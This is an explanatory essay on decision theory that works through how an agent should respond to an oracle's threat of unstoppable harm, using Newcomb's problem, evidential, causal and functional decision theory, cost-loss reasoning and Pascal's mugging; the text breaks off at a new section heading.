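# How to decide when an oracle threatens harm and cannot be stopped

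## The problem and the tools needed to think about it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, meaning anyone who has a choice to make, should choose when the results are uncertain. A good part of its philosophical literature since 1969 concerns agents who deal with an oracle, a being that predicts choices with known, high accuracy. (Most authors call it a predictor.) Accuracy here means the probability that the prediction matches the agent's actual choice. The best-known oracle gives away money, but an oracle can also make threats.

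Suppose an oracle sends an agent a message saying that it wants $1,000 and that a harm is coming which nobody can prevent. The agent would give $1,000,000 to avoid this harm. She has every reason to think that the oracle is truthful and can do what it describes. Should she pay?

Paying $1,000 to avoid a $1 million loss would be an easy choice if the payment prevented the loss, but the oracle says that nobody can prevent it. If that includes the agent, she would lose $1,000 without preventing the harm. If paying would avert the harm, then the agent can prevent it, contrary to the message. She needs to know which of these the oracle means.

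### What "cannot be stopped" means

"Cannot be stopped" may mean only that the agent cannot disable the oracle, overpower it or hide from it. The victim of an armed robbery is in the same position, and hands over the wallet expecting this to change what the robber does. If the oracle will do the harm if she refuses but not if she pays, then paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs her $1,000,000. Her inability to fight the oracle does not weaken her reason to pay.

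Or they may mean that the harmful process is already running, with a timer counting down. A running timer can still have an off switch, and if the oracle will press it once the money arrives, payment matters as much as before. But the oracle may instead have started a timer with no off switch yesterday, because it predicted that she would refuse today. Nothing she does now can affect that timer. Even so, refusal still correlates with harm about as reliably as the oracle predicts, and most agents who pay discover that no timer was ever running. Philosophers have argued for more than half a century about whether such a correlation gives anyone a reason to act.

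Finally, the oracle may do the harm whether she pays or refuses, and it would have done so whatever it had predicted about her. Only this kind of unconditional harm is independent of her choice. She loses $1,001,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she should refuse.

### Believing the oracle and obeying it

Whether an agent has reason to comply with a threat depends on the harm difference, which is the probability of harm if she refuses minus the probability of harm if she complies. The overall probability of harm can be a poor guide. An agent who faces an unconditional harm can be certain that it will come and have no reason to comply, since complying would not prevent it. An agent who has resolved to pay a reliable extortionist is nearly certain that no harm will come, but she has an excellent reason to pay. Advising an agent to act as if the threat is real therefore confuses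 whether the harm will come with whether believing so favours complying.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* makes a related distinction, reserving the word "threat" for claims that a speaker makes to motivate the hearer. "If it rains tomorrow, I'll kill you" is phrased like a conditional threat, but the hearer can't comply because the condition is the weather. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, likewise compares credible threats with other claims of impending harm, such as warnings. Anderson is asking what makes threatening wrong, but the comparison also helps in deciding how to respond. A storm warning gives people a reason to board up their windows, but no reason to give the forecaster anything. The oracle's message combines the demand of a threat with a forecast's claim that "nobody can prevent it."

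So the agent has to work out how the harm depends on what she does, and decision theory has a standard way to represent this.

### Acts, states, outcomes and dominance

The *acts* are the options open to the agent. The *states* are the ways the world might be that bear on how things turn out. An act together with a state fixes an *outcome*, and a number called its *utility* measures how much the agent values it. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, uses the example of an umbrella. Getting wet has a utility of −10, carrying an umbrella on a dry day −1, and the other two outcomes 0. With a 30 percent chance of rain, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of −0.7 and leaving it −3. The agent should take it even though rain is unlikely. (In the cases that follow, one dollar counts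 as one unit of utility.)

Sometimes the agent can choose without estimating probabilities. One act *dominates* another if it is never worse and sometimes better, with the state of the world held fixed. Holding a fact fixed means treating it as the same under every option being compared. If one act dominates all the others, it seems that the agent should choose it.

Dominance reasoning can go badly wrong if the states depend on what the agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass the exam, and also if he is going to fail, so he had better not study. Schwarz's *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives numbers for a version of this example. Passing is worth 1 if the student studies and 5 if she doesn't; failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't. Not studying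 is therefore better whether she passes or fails. But this comparison ignores the effect of studying on her chance of passing, which is 90 percent if she studies and 20 percent if she doesn't. When those chances are included, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying −0.6.

Anyone under threat can make the same bad argument. A robbery victim could reason that the robber will either shoot or not, that he is better off with his wallet in both cases, and that he should therefore keep it. In the oracle's case, refusing is $1,000 better than paying whether or not the harm comes. This settles the question only if the harm is independent of the payment.

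Schwarz distinguishes three senses in which a state can be independent of an act. It is *logically* independent if every combination of the two is possible. This requirement is far too weak, since the student can study and still fail. The state is *probabilistically* independent if supposing that the agent performs the act does not change the state's probability, and *causally* independent if the act has no influence on it. The student's result is neither probabilistically nor causally independent of whether she studies, so she need not choose between these two senses. An oracle's prediction can be causally independent of a choice but not probabilistically independent of it, because the prediction can track the choice without being influenced by it.

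### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the classic example in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Nozick asked readers to imagine a being in whose predictions they had "enormous confidence". *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets the predictor's accuracy at 99 percent.

Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The oracle has already predicted her choice. If it predicted that she would take only box B, it put $1,000,000 in that box, and if it predicted that she would take both, it left the box empty. Then it went away. She knows all of this.

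| | Oracle predicted one box | Oracle predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An adherent of evidential decision theory (EDT) lets the probability of the states vary with the act. If the agent takes one box, the oracle has very probably foreseen it. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) gives the arithmetic:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

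Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

An adherent of causal decision theory (CDT) replies that the agent's choice can't change whether the money is already in box B. The probability that the box is full, *q*, is therefore the same for both choices. One-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 plus $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of *q*.

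With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher evidential expected utility whenever the oracle is more than 50.05 percent accurate. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) uses this low threshold to describe versions of the experiment that somebody could run, with a predictor that exploits ordinary statistical patterns in people. The predictor examines the participant but cannot see the future. The contents of the boxes are then fixed, and the participant starts thinking about her choice only after that, with as much time as she likes. The prediction can depend on her choice probabilistically without depending on it causally. Neal argues that the rational choice in these realistic versions is to take both boxes.

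The simplest argument for taking one box is that one-boxers get rich. Almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, almost everyone who takes two leaves with a thousand, and the agent can decide which group to join. Two-boxers answer that one-boxers are rich because the oracle gave them a full box. Schwarz compares them to people who fly business class, who are richer than people in economy but were not made richer by the ticket. Two-boxers also imagine a friend who can see into box B and has agreed to signal which choice would leave the agent better off. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent knows this in advance, so it would be strange for her to need the signal before taking both boxes.

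The friend argument is hard to refute. It shows that two-boxing is better given the contents, whatever they are, but a one-boxer can grant this and still deny that the agent should reason with the contents held fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some causal theorists as conceding that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the oracle makes its prediction, although one-boxing itself remains irrational at the time of choice. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0 percent of professional philosophers chose two boxes and 31.2 percent chose one.

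Newcomb's problem becomes a threat if its gains are replaced with losses. Suppose an oracle demands $1,000 from an agent. Yesterday it predicted, with 99 percent accuracy, whether she would pay, and it started a timer if and only if it predicted that she would refuse. If the timer is running, she will lose $1,000,000 whatever she does now. The oracle sends the same demand to everyone, so receiving one reveals nothing about the prediction. If she pays, she loses $1,000 and has a 1 percent chance of losing another $1,000,000, for an expected loss of $11,000. If she refuses, her expected loss is $990,000. But the timer is already either running or not, and in both cases refusing leaves her $1,000 better off. The amounts are the same as in the version with boxes, and anyone with a settled view of that version should apply it here.

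### Three decision theories

EDT, CDT and a newer rival, functional decision theory (FDT), are all theories of expected utility. They differ over what "the probability of this outcome *if* the agent does *a*" should mean. In the formulas below, *a* is an act, V is the value of the outcome, and E is the expectation, or probability-weighted average. Under each theory, the agent should choose the act that gives the highest value in that theory's formula.

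**Evidential decision theory.** The agent should choose the act that would be the best news to learn she had chosen. The formula is

E(V | a)

which reads "the expected value, given that the agent does *a*". She takes her present beliefs, adds the information that she does *a*, and works out how good the world then looks on average. One attraction is economy. As Schwarz points out, probability is much better understood than causation, and this formula uses nothing else.

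The standard objection to EDT uses a case in which smoking does not cause cancer, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. In Schwarz's version, the agent gains 1 unit of utility by smoking and loses 10 by getting cancer. She thinks cancer is 80 percent likely if she smokes and 20 percent likely if she abstains. Smoking then scores −7 and abstaining −2, so EDT seems to forbid a harmless pleasure because smoking would be evidence that she has the gene. Defenders of EDT answer that she can already feel the desire to smoke. The desire is evidence about the gene, and acting on it provides no further evidence, so the two probabilities should be equal and EDT permits her to smoke. This reply, called the "tickle defence", works if the gene operates through something the agent can notice in herself.

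**Causal decision theory.** The agent should choose the act whose effects are best in expectation. The formula is

E(V | do(a))

where "do" is an operator due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To apply it, the agent draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. She sets her act to *a*, deletes the arrows that lead into the act, and recalculates everything downstream of it. Everything else keeps the probability it had. In Newcomb's problem no arrow runs from the choice to box B, so the probability of a full box stays put and two-boxing wins.

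Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses a population to explain how causal decision theory differs from EDT. The evidential formula corresponds to the average utility among people who in fact smoke, while the causal formula corresponds to the average utility if an outside intervention made everybody smoke. The two averages differ when a gene makes some people smoke and also makes them ill.

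**Functional decision theory.** The agent should choose as if settling the output of her decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted. The formula is

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P stands for the agent's beliefs, G for a diagram of what depends on what, and x for what she has observed. FDT(P, G, x) is the decision procedure's output given those inputs. The agent uses the same intervention operator as in CDT, but applies it to this output rather than to her bodily movement, which is only one of the things that follow from the output.

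Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7336 the other will too, because both answers depend on the same sum. They call this *subjunctive dependence*. An oracle with a good model of the agent is like the other calculator. When the agent imagines her reasoning leading to "one box", she must imagine the oracle's model giving the same result, so the probability of a full box becomes 0.99. FDT therefore yields the same expected values as EDT, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. In the smoking case it gives the same answer as CDT, because a gene doesn't model anyone's reasoning.

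Yudkowsky and Soares have a good argument that this difference between an oracle and a gene is real. A follower of CDT who could *precommit* (bind herself in advance to an act she may not want to perform when the time comes) would gladly commit to one-boxing before the oracle predicts, since that causes the box to fill, but she would see no point in committing not to smoke.

FDT has its own problem. It requires us to ask what would have followed if a procedure that yields "one box" from given inputs had yielded "two boxes" from them instead. But the procedure's output is logically necessary, so this is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were some other number. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody yet knows how to construct the diagram G in general. What to draw is fairly obvious in the cases discussed so far, but it may not be for an oracle whose methods are obscure.

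The theories also agree in some cases. If the harm is unconditional, paying doesn't change its probability under any of the three formulas. Paying only loses the agent $1,000, so she should refuse. If a robber makes no predictions and waits to see what the victim does, the victim's act causes everything that correlates with it, and the formulas again give the same answer. The theories can disagree when the oracle has acted on a prediction.

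### Policies and updateless choice

So far the agent has been choosing a single act after hearing the demand. She could instead choose a *policy*, a rule fixed in advance for what to do in each situation she might face. Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, defines a policy formally as a function from observations to actions. *Updateless choice* means choosing the policy that looked best before any observation was made, and keeping to it. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* credits the idea in this form to Wei Dai, and contrasts it with CDT and EDT, under which the agent picks the best act by her current beliefs. The usual illustration comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the promise but detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Once in the city, the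 agent gains nothing by paying, so under both CDT and EDT she keeps her money. If she knows this about herself, she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will very probably leave her behind. If death counts as a loss of $1,000,000, the expected loss, judged from the desert, is $10,990 for a policy of paying and $990,000 for a policy of not paying, so the updateless agent pays even though she is already safe.

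FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares present it gives the same verdict, but the two ideas are separable. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats them as answers to different questions: what the agent should regard as depending on her choice, and whether she should act as she would earlier have bound herself to act. Someone could take the evidential view on the first question and still be updateless. Critics object to the second idea. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that when both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, taking both is plainly rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though people who take only one mostly end up with the million. A threatener's demand is one of the observations that a policy covers, so an agent's policy may affect whether she ever receives the demand, as in blackmail by a predictor.

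## Step one: how likely is the harm, and what does it depend on?

The oracle's message gives the agent a price of $1,000 and a harm that she would pay $1,000,000 to avoid. Call the price c and the harm H. Let p(refuse) be the probability that the harm comes if she refuses, and p(pay) the probability that it comes if she pays. Refusing then has an expected loss of p(refuse) × H. Paying has an expected loss of c + p(pay) × H, since she loses the price whether or not the harm follows. Paying is cheaper when

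c + p(pay) × H < p(refuse) × H

Subtracting p(pay) × H from both sides and dividing by H gives

p(refuse) − p(pay) > c/H

The left side is the harm difference. With the oracle's figures, c/H is 0.001, so paying makes sense only if it lowers the probability of harm by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The derivation assumes that losing the $1,000 and also suffering the harm is exactly as bad as the sum of the two losses.

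Meteorologists have used a close relative of this test for a century. *Predictability and economic value* traces their "cost-loss model" to work by Ångström in 1922. Someone who faces bad weather, such as ice on a road, can spend C on protection or risk losing L. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, say to protect when the forecast probability exceeds C/L. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, that means protecting whenever the forecast probability is above 10 percent. The rule can use the probability of bad weather alone because the model assumes protection always works, so protecting lowers the probability of loss from that number to zero. An agent under threat can't assume that paying will always prevent the harm.

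### A certain harm and a doubtful one

Suppose the agent is certain that the harm will come whatever she does. Suppose instead that she thinks the oracle is probably bluffing, and gives it a 10 percent chance of doing the harm if she refuses and no chance if she pays.

| | Harm if she refuses | Harm if she pays | Harm difference | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
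| Certain and unconditional | 100% | 100% | 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Doubtful, conditional on refusal | 10% | 0% | 0.1 | $100,000 | $1,000 |

The more credible threat gives her less reason to comply. She should refuse the oracle she fully believes and pay the one she mostly disbelieves, if she considers that second case on its own.

"Taking the case singly" matters because paying can cost more than the sum demanded. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500, and she demands $1,000. For Bob c/H is 0.1, so considering this demand alone, he should pay if that makes her more than ten percentage points less likely to press the button. But if other people hear that Bob pays, they may threaten him too, and the true c includes whatever he expects to lose to them.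 In the 10 percent case above, the agent would need to expect more than $99,000 in further losses of this kind before refusing became cheaper. The c/H test applies to a single demand, so it can't settle whether the agent should adopt a policy on threats before she receives any.

Political scientists who study coercion between states have reached a similar conclusion about credibility. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that a coercer needs a credible threat to punish refusal and also a credible assurance of restraint if the target complies. They take the point from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote of a gunman that "giving notice of unconditional intent to shoot gives him no choice", where "him" is the person at gunpoint. Their two requirements fit into the test directly. If the credibility of the threat is p(refuse), and the credibility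 of the assurance is the probability that no harm follows payment, then

harm difference = credibility of threat + credibility of assurance − 1

A perfectly credible threat with no assurance at all gives a harm difference of zero.

It is often hard to make both threats and assurances credible. Cebul and colleagues gave a sample of US citizens a hypothetical dispute with China, varying how powerful China was and whether it had shown restraint in the past. Greater power made China's threats more credible and its assurances less so, while a reputation for restraint made its assurances more credible. Respondents were more willing to go along with China's demands when they believed both the threats and the assurances. What governments do in a real crisis may differ from what people say they would favour in an imagined one.

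There is also historical evidence in Pauly's book *The Art of Coercion* (2025). Its introduction, *When Do Threats Work?*, cites estimates that threats by the United States have succeeded between 18 and 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts. Pauly thinks that missing assurances explain many of the failures. In the 1990s Iraqi leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions against them. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with weapons inspectors or without them, and he chose to do without the inspectors. Iran did scale back its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 although nobody had tried to assure it of anything, but its concessions were only partial, and the threat that followed the invasion of Iraq was very severe. When H is large, c/H is small, so even a doubtful chance of avoiding the harm can justify a concession.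 Four detailed cases can't establish how often assurances decide the outcome, but they show that governments consider what compliance would change as well as whether the threat is serious.

### What the harm may depend on

To estimate the harm difference, the agent has to ask what settles whether the harm comes. There are four main possibilities.

| What the harm depends on | Example | Harm difference |
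|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the agent | The oracle starts a timer with no off switch for everybody | 0 |
| Her act | The oracle waits, and does the harm if no money arrives | As high as 1 |
| A prediction of her act | The oracle started the timer yesterday if it foresaw that she would refuse | 0.98 at 99 percent accuracy under EDT and FDT; 0 under CDT |
| Her type | The oracle harms everyone who carries a certain gene, whether they pay or not | 0, if she knows whether she carries it |

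The decision theories differ on whether to hold a past prediction fixed, so they differ on how to compute the difference in the row about predictions.

Usually the agent won't know which row describes her situation, so she has to average over them. Suppose she thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the harm is unconditional, a 4 percent chance that the oracle is bluffing and will do nothing, and a 1 percent chance that it will do the harm only if she refuses. The probability of harm is then 0.96 if she refuses and 0.95 if she pays. The difference of 0.01 is ten times the threshold. Refusing has an expected loss of $960,000 and paying one of $951,000, so she should pay, even though she thinks the money will very likely be wasted. When the price is a thousandth of the harm, being fairly sure that the harm can't be prevented doesn't justify refusing.

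She must also subtract any chance that paying makes matters worse. The oracle might despise people who give in, or take her payment as a sign that she has more money to lose. If she sees a 1 percent chance that it harms only those who refuse and a 0.95 percent chance that it harms only those who pay, the harm difference drops to 0.0005 and she should keep her money.

### The oracle has to respond to the choice

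A prediction can matter to the agent only if the oracle's action varies with her choice. In Newcomb's problem it doesn't have to vary much. If the oracle is right with probability p about both one-boxers and two-boxers, the probability of a full box is p for someone who takes one box and 1 − p for someone who takes both. The difference is 2p − 1. One-boxing has the higher evidential expected utility only if this difference exceeds the ratio of the small prize to the large one, again 0.001, so p has to exceed 50.05 percent.

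Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, derived the same figure in a more general form. Lewis did not assume that the predictor is equally good with both kinds of people. He took the probability that it is right about someone who takes the thousand, and the probability that it is right about someone who declines it, and averaged them. Expected value as EDT computes it favours declining the thousand if this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. (Lewis himself would have taken the thousand however reliable the predictor was. For him the threshold marks the point at which the two views of rational choice start to disagree.)

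The average matters because overall accuracy can mislead. Suppose that 99 of every 100 people refuse the oracle's demands, and the oracle predicts "refuse" for everyone without looking at them. It is right 99 percent of the time, but it is right about all the refusers and none of the payers, so Lewis's average is 0.5, and no theory gives the agent a reason to pay. If this oracle starts a timer whenever it predicts refusal, it starts one for everyone. An agent who hears that an oracle is right 99 percent of the time should therefore ask how often it was right about the people who paid.

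Lewis's paper also has a version of the prisoner's dilemma that makes the need for sensitivity easy to see. Two prisoners in separate rooms may each take $1,000 or leave it. Each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the $1,000, and neither can influence the other's choice. If the two think very alike, each one's choice is good evidence about the other's, just as a choice in Newcomb's problem is good evidence about the prediction. Lewis holds that the two problems are the same.

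If the other prisoner is replaced with a rock that has the word "cooperate" written on it, the rock will never take the thousand. The agent will receive her million whatever she does, so she should take the thousand as well. Followers of EDT, CDT and FDT can all agree on this. FDT recommends cooperating or one-boxing only where the other side's behaviour depends on the agent's decision. If somebody fills box B for every visitor without making a prediction, the FDT agent takes both boxes. The case of the rock would change if the agent thought she was much more likely to face other players who cooperate only with people who would cooperate even with a rock, because her decision would then affect her expected winnings from those players.

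A threat can be like the rock. If the oracle has already decided to do harm tomorrow and will do it whether or not she pays, its skill at prediction makes no difference, even if it knows she will pay. She has a reason to pay only if she has some evidence that this knowledge affects what the oracle does.

### Planning for a harm that will come anyway

An agent may still be able to reduce the damage from an unconditional harm. Suppose the oracle demands $1,000 and will burn down her house tonight whatever she does. The house contains furniture worth $20,000, and she can hire a van to move it out for $500. She should refuse the demand, because paying wouldn't save the house, and hire the van, which would leave her $19,500 better off than doing nothing.

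The same test covers both decisions, with different harms. Paying the oracle doesn't change the probability that she loses the house. If the fire is certain, hiring the van lowers the probability that she loses the furniture from 1 to 0, far more than the required $500/$20,000, or 0.025. She is like the forecaster's client, who can't stop the ice but can salt the road. Whether to hire the van depends on the plain probability of the fire. At 10 percent the van saves an expected $2,000 and is worth hiring, while at 2 percent it saves only $400 and isn't. So better evidence that the fire is coming can strengthen her reason to move the furniture without giving her any reason to pay the oracle.

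Preparation can also mean holding off on plans. If she planned to spend $10,000 on a new roof next week, she should at least wait until tomorrow to sign the contract.

### When losses don't add up

A large harm can change what money is worth to the person who suffers it. Suppose the agent has $1,002,000 and the harm would take $1,000,000 of it. A payment of $1,000 would be about 0.1% of her money if the harm doesn't happen, but half of her remaining $2,000 if it does.

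The test needs a small repair to allow for this. Let a be the cost to her, in utility, of paying when no harm comes, and b the cost of paying when it does. H is now the utility that she loses through the harm if she has not paid. Paying is better when

harm difference > [(1 − p(pay)) × a + p(pay) × b] / H

This test replaces the fixed price c with an average of what the payment costs with and without the harm, weighted by the chance that the harm comes even though she pays. If a and b are equal, it is the same as the original test.

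Suppose that her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, a common assumption under which every halving of her wealth is equally bad. If she is sure that payment will protect her, the threshold is about 0.00016. This is lower than before because losing $1,000 matters little to someone with a million, compared with losing nearly everything. If she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the harm will come even if she pays, the threshold rises to about 0.056. Paying must then lower the probability of harm by more than five percentage points to be worthwhile, because there is a good chance that she will be left with very little and badly miss the $1,000.

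If the harm is unconditional, the repair doesn't change the verdict. The harm difference is zero, so she should refuse as long as the money would be worth anything to her if the harm happens. It may be worth nothing if the harm is her own death tonight and she has nobody to leave the money to. She is then indifferent between paying and refusing, so even a very slight chance that the oracle will relent is reason enough to pay.

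### Power, honesty and accuracy

The agent still needs a way to estimate these probabilities. An oracle's threat combines several claims that can be true or false separately. The first is that the oracle has the power to do the harm. The second is that it is honest and will do what it says, whether she refuses or complies. If the harm depends on a prediction, a third claim is that the prediction is accurate.

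Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for the others. An oracle that correctly names what she will order for lunch thirty days in a row has shown that it can predict her, but not that it can destroy anything or that it keeps its word. Someone who blows up an empty building has shown that he has power, but not whether he will leave her alone once he has the money.

She can combine the claims by multiplying their probabilities, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier claims are true. Say she gives a 20 percent chance that the oracle has the power to set the timer and, if it does, a 50 percent chance that it used that power as described. If it did, and it is 99 percent accurate about both payers and refusers, the harm is 98 percentage points more likely for those who refuse. Suppose also that there is no harm if either of the first two claims is false. The harm difference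 is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.98, or 0.098, for anyone who counts differences that arise through a prediction. This is far above 0.001, even though she gives the story only a 10 percent chance of being true.

A more honest oracle doesn't always give her more reason to pay. If its claim that nobody can prevent the harm includes her, then the more honest the oracle is, the less her payment can achieve.

### Pascal's mugging

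Because c/H shrinks as H grows, someone who wants money can make up for a lack of credibility by threatening something worse. If the harm is a thousand times as bad, the threat only has to be a thousandth as believable. This leads to an absurd result when the threatened harm is large enough.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The carets are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 means 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, which is 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many 3s in it. Each added caret repeats the previous operation, so 3^^^^3 is larger still. Nobody would believe the stranger, but it is unclear whether anyone can disbelieve him enough to justify refusing. If the agent values the lives equally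 and without limit, c/H is the utility of five dollars divided by the value of 3^^^^3 lives, and any positive harm difference she could write in ordinary decimals is larger.

She can't assume that such an extravagant claim has a correspondingly tiny probability. Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI that gives a hypothesis lower probability the longer the computer program needed to describe it, with each additional bit halving the probability. This is a standard way of making precise the idea that simpler explanations are more likely. But a short program can produce 3^^^^3, so the number of lives can grow vastly faster than the probability shrinks.

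*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turns the threat into an offer. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a magical reward tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers at one in a quadrillion, and the chance that he has them and will also keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, so Pascal can expect to gain 100 happy days in return for a wallet worth one. Pascal's utility has no upper limit and he can find no flaw in the arithmetic, so he hands over the wallet.

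Yudkowsky later objected that these figures are too small to raise the real difficulty, which begins with numbers too large for any plausible complexity penalty to offset. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) he was willing to assign such a stranger's story a probability below one in 10<sup>18</sup>, which would be enough to turn down Bostrom's final offer. The change from threat to offer also matters because, as *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out, a commitment to ignore all blackmail gives an agent a reason to refuse the threat but not the offer. The replies below would deal with both if they worked.

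**Bounded utility.** The agent might hold that there is a limit to how bad outcomes can be. If no outcome could be more than, say, a billion times as bad for her as losing five dollars, then c/H for a five-dollar demand is at least one in a billion. She can then refuse any mugger who doesn't persuade her that the harm difference is larger than one in a billion.

There is also a mathematical reason to take this reply seriously, which doesn't depend on muggers. De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that if an agent's probabilities depend on program length in this way, and a program could compute her utility function, then her expected utilities converge to definite values if and only if that function is bounded. Without a bound, there is always a sequence of hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink,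 so the sum doesn't converge and she can't compare paying with refusing, or any other two options. De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) lists other solutions, such as considering fewer hypotheses or using a utility function that no program can compute, but suggests that a bound may be the simplest.

Wherever the bound lies, further victims hardly count near it, so an agent would give up almost nothing to halve a catastrophe that was already close to the limit. Somebody who thinks that every death is as bad as the one before can't accept this. A very high bound is easier to accept but leaves her open to muggers who threaten less harm. The reply does block the argument, but she needs a reason for her bound other than that it lets her refuse to pay.

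**Priors that fall with the size of the claim.** She could instead make the probability fall as fast as the stakes rise. Yudkowsky credits the economist Robin Hanson with a reason for doing so. If a huge number of people, N, exist, only a few of them can be in a position to decide the fate of all N. The chance that a given person is one of them is therefore roughly 1/N. Multiplying this chance by N lives gives an ordinary number, however large N is. Yudkowsky calls this reduction in probability a "leverage penalty".

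The objection to the penalty is that it seems to make the agent unteachable. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger responds to the agent's doubts by tearing open the sky, and she still replies that the evidence is too weak. Given the penalty, she is right, because evidence that could overcome odds of 3^^^3 to one would have to be stronger than anything a human brain could take in in a century. She would also have to reject a well-confirmed theory of physics if it implied that people now alive could affect enough future lives.

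A partial answer is that she can pay without being convinced. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger's story is true than if it is false, the probability of the story rises from 1/N to a billion over N, and the expected benefit of paying is now a billion lives. Her response depends on how strong the evidence is and no longer on how many lives the mugger names. This is sensible, but Yudkowsky was uneasy about someone handing over money while almost certain that it will do no good. He adopted the penalty, together with the usual one for complexity, as the best candidate he knew of, but still described the problem as wide open.

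*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) raises a different worry by continuing Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal proposes a probability that falls in proportion to the number of days promised. The mugger then says his boss has enough colleagues silently making the same promise to make the expected value infinite again. Pascal can respond with a probability that falls exponentially, but he admits that his only reason for choosing it is to keep his wallet. Hanson gives a better reason for the penalty, deriving it from the number of people who can hold such a position. It is less clear how his argument applies to Bostrom's version, where Pascal himself gets all the happy days.

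**Offsetting possibilities.** Hiller and Hasan's own reply is that there may be many muggers. The mugger might reward Pascal for handing over the wallet, but someone else in the alley might give him exactly the same reward for keeping it. The mugger mentions only the first of these remote possibilities, and once Pascal considers both, he has no reason to think either more likely. In the case of a threat, p(refuse) and p(pay) are both minute and equal, so the harm difference is zero.

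This reply is narrower than a rule of ignoring all tiny probabilities, which Hiller and Hasan reject. Pascal may worry that the mugger is about to knock him out. The chance of this in any particular quadrillionth of a second is minute, so the rule would let him ignore each of these chances, and therefore the whole danger. But he should step back, because doing so reduces every one of these chances and no opposing chances offset them.

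Yudkowsky had already argued that the opposite possibilities won't cancel exactly. The mugger said that refusal would bring the harm, and people do what they say more often than chance would predict. However slight that connection is, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 lives makes it decisive. Hiller and Hasan answer that the demand is evidence against the mugger, since a being with unlimited powers would hardly need someone's wallet. This is a good reason to think that he has no powers, but it doesn't show that the possibilities cancel. If his having powers becomes a thousand times less likely, the chances of harm after refusal and after payment both shrink by a factor of a thousand, and whichever was larger is still larger. For the difference to be zero, Pascal has to judge that a mugger who did have such powers would be exactly as likely to punish payment as refusal. That may be a reasonable view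 of such a strange being, but with 3^^^^3 lives at stake, the two chances have to match more exactly than anyone could have grounds for believing.

Each of the three replies therefore has a drawback. Only a bound on utility keeps c/H above a fixed positive minimum whatever the mugger says. An agent who rejects the bound has to change something else to make her expected utilities converge, for instance by adding the leverage penalty or considering fewer hypotheses. Refusing to believe in magic doesn't remove the difficulty. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, constructs a mugging from realistic guesses about how everyday actions might, with minute probability, affect humanity's long-term future.

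The oracle that wants $1,000 raises none of these problems. It threatens a loss of $1,000,000, so the agent needs to know whether paying would change the chance of that loss by more than one in a thousand. People deal with smaller probabilities when they buy insurance, and ordinary evidence about the oracle's past behaviour can settle whether the change is that large.

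## Step two: what does the oracle's announcement let you hold fixed?

Suppose the agent now believes whatever the oracle tells her, and it announces that she will lose $1,000,000. To find the harm difference, she needs the probability of the loss under each option. It would be a mistake to take both probabilities from the announcement and reason that the loss will happen whether she pays or refuses, so the difference is zero and she should keep her $1,000. Refusing may well be the right choice, but this argument doesn't show that it is. Philosophers have known another form of the argument for more than two thousand years.

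### The idle argument

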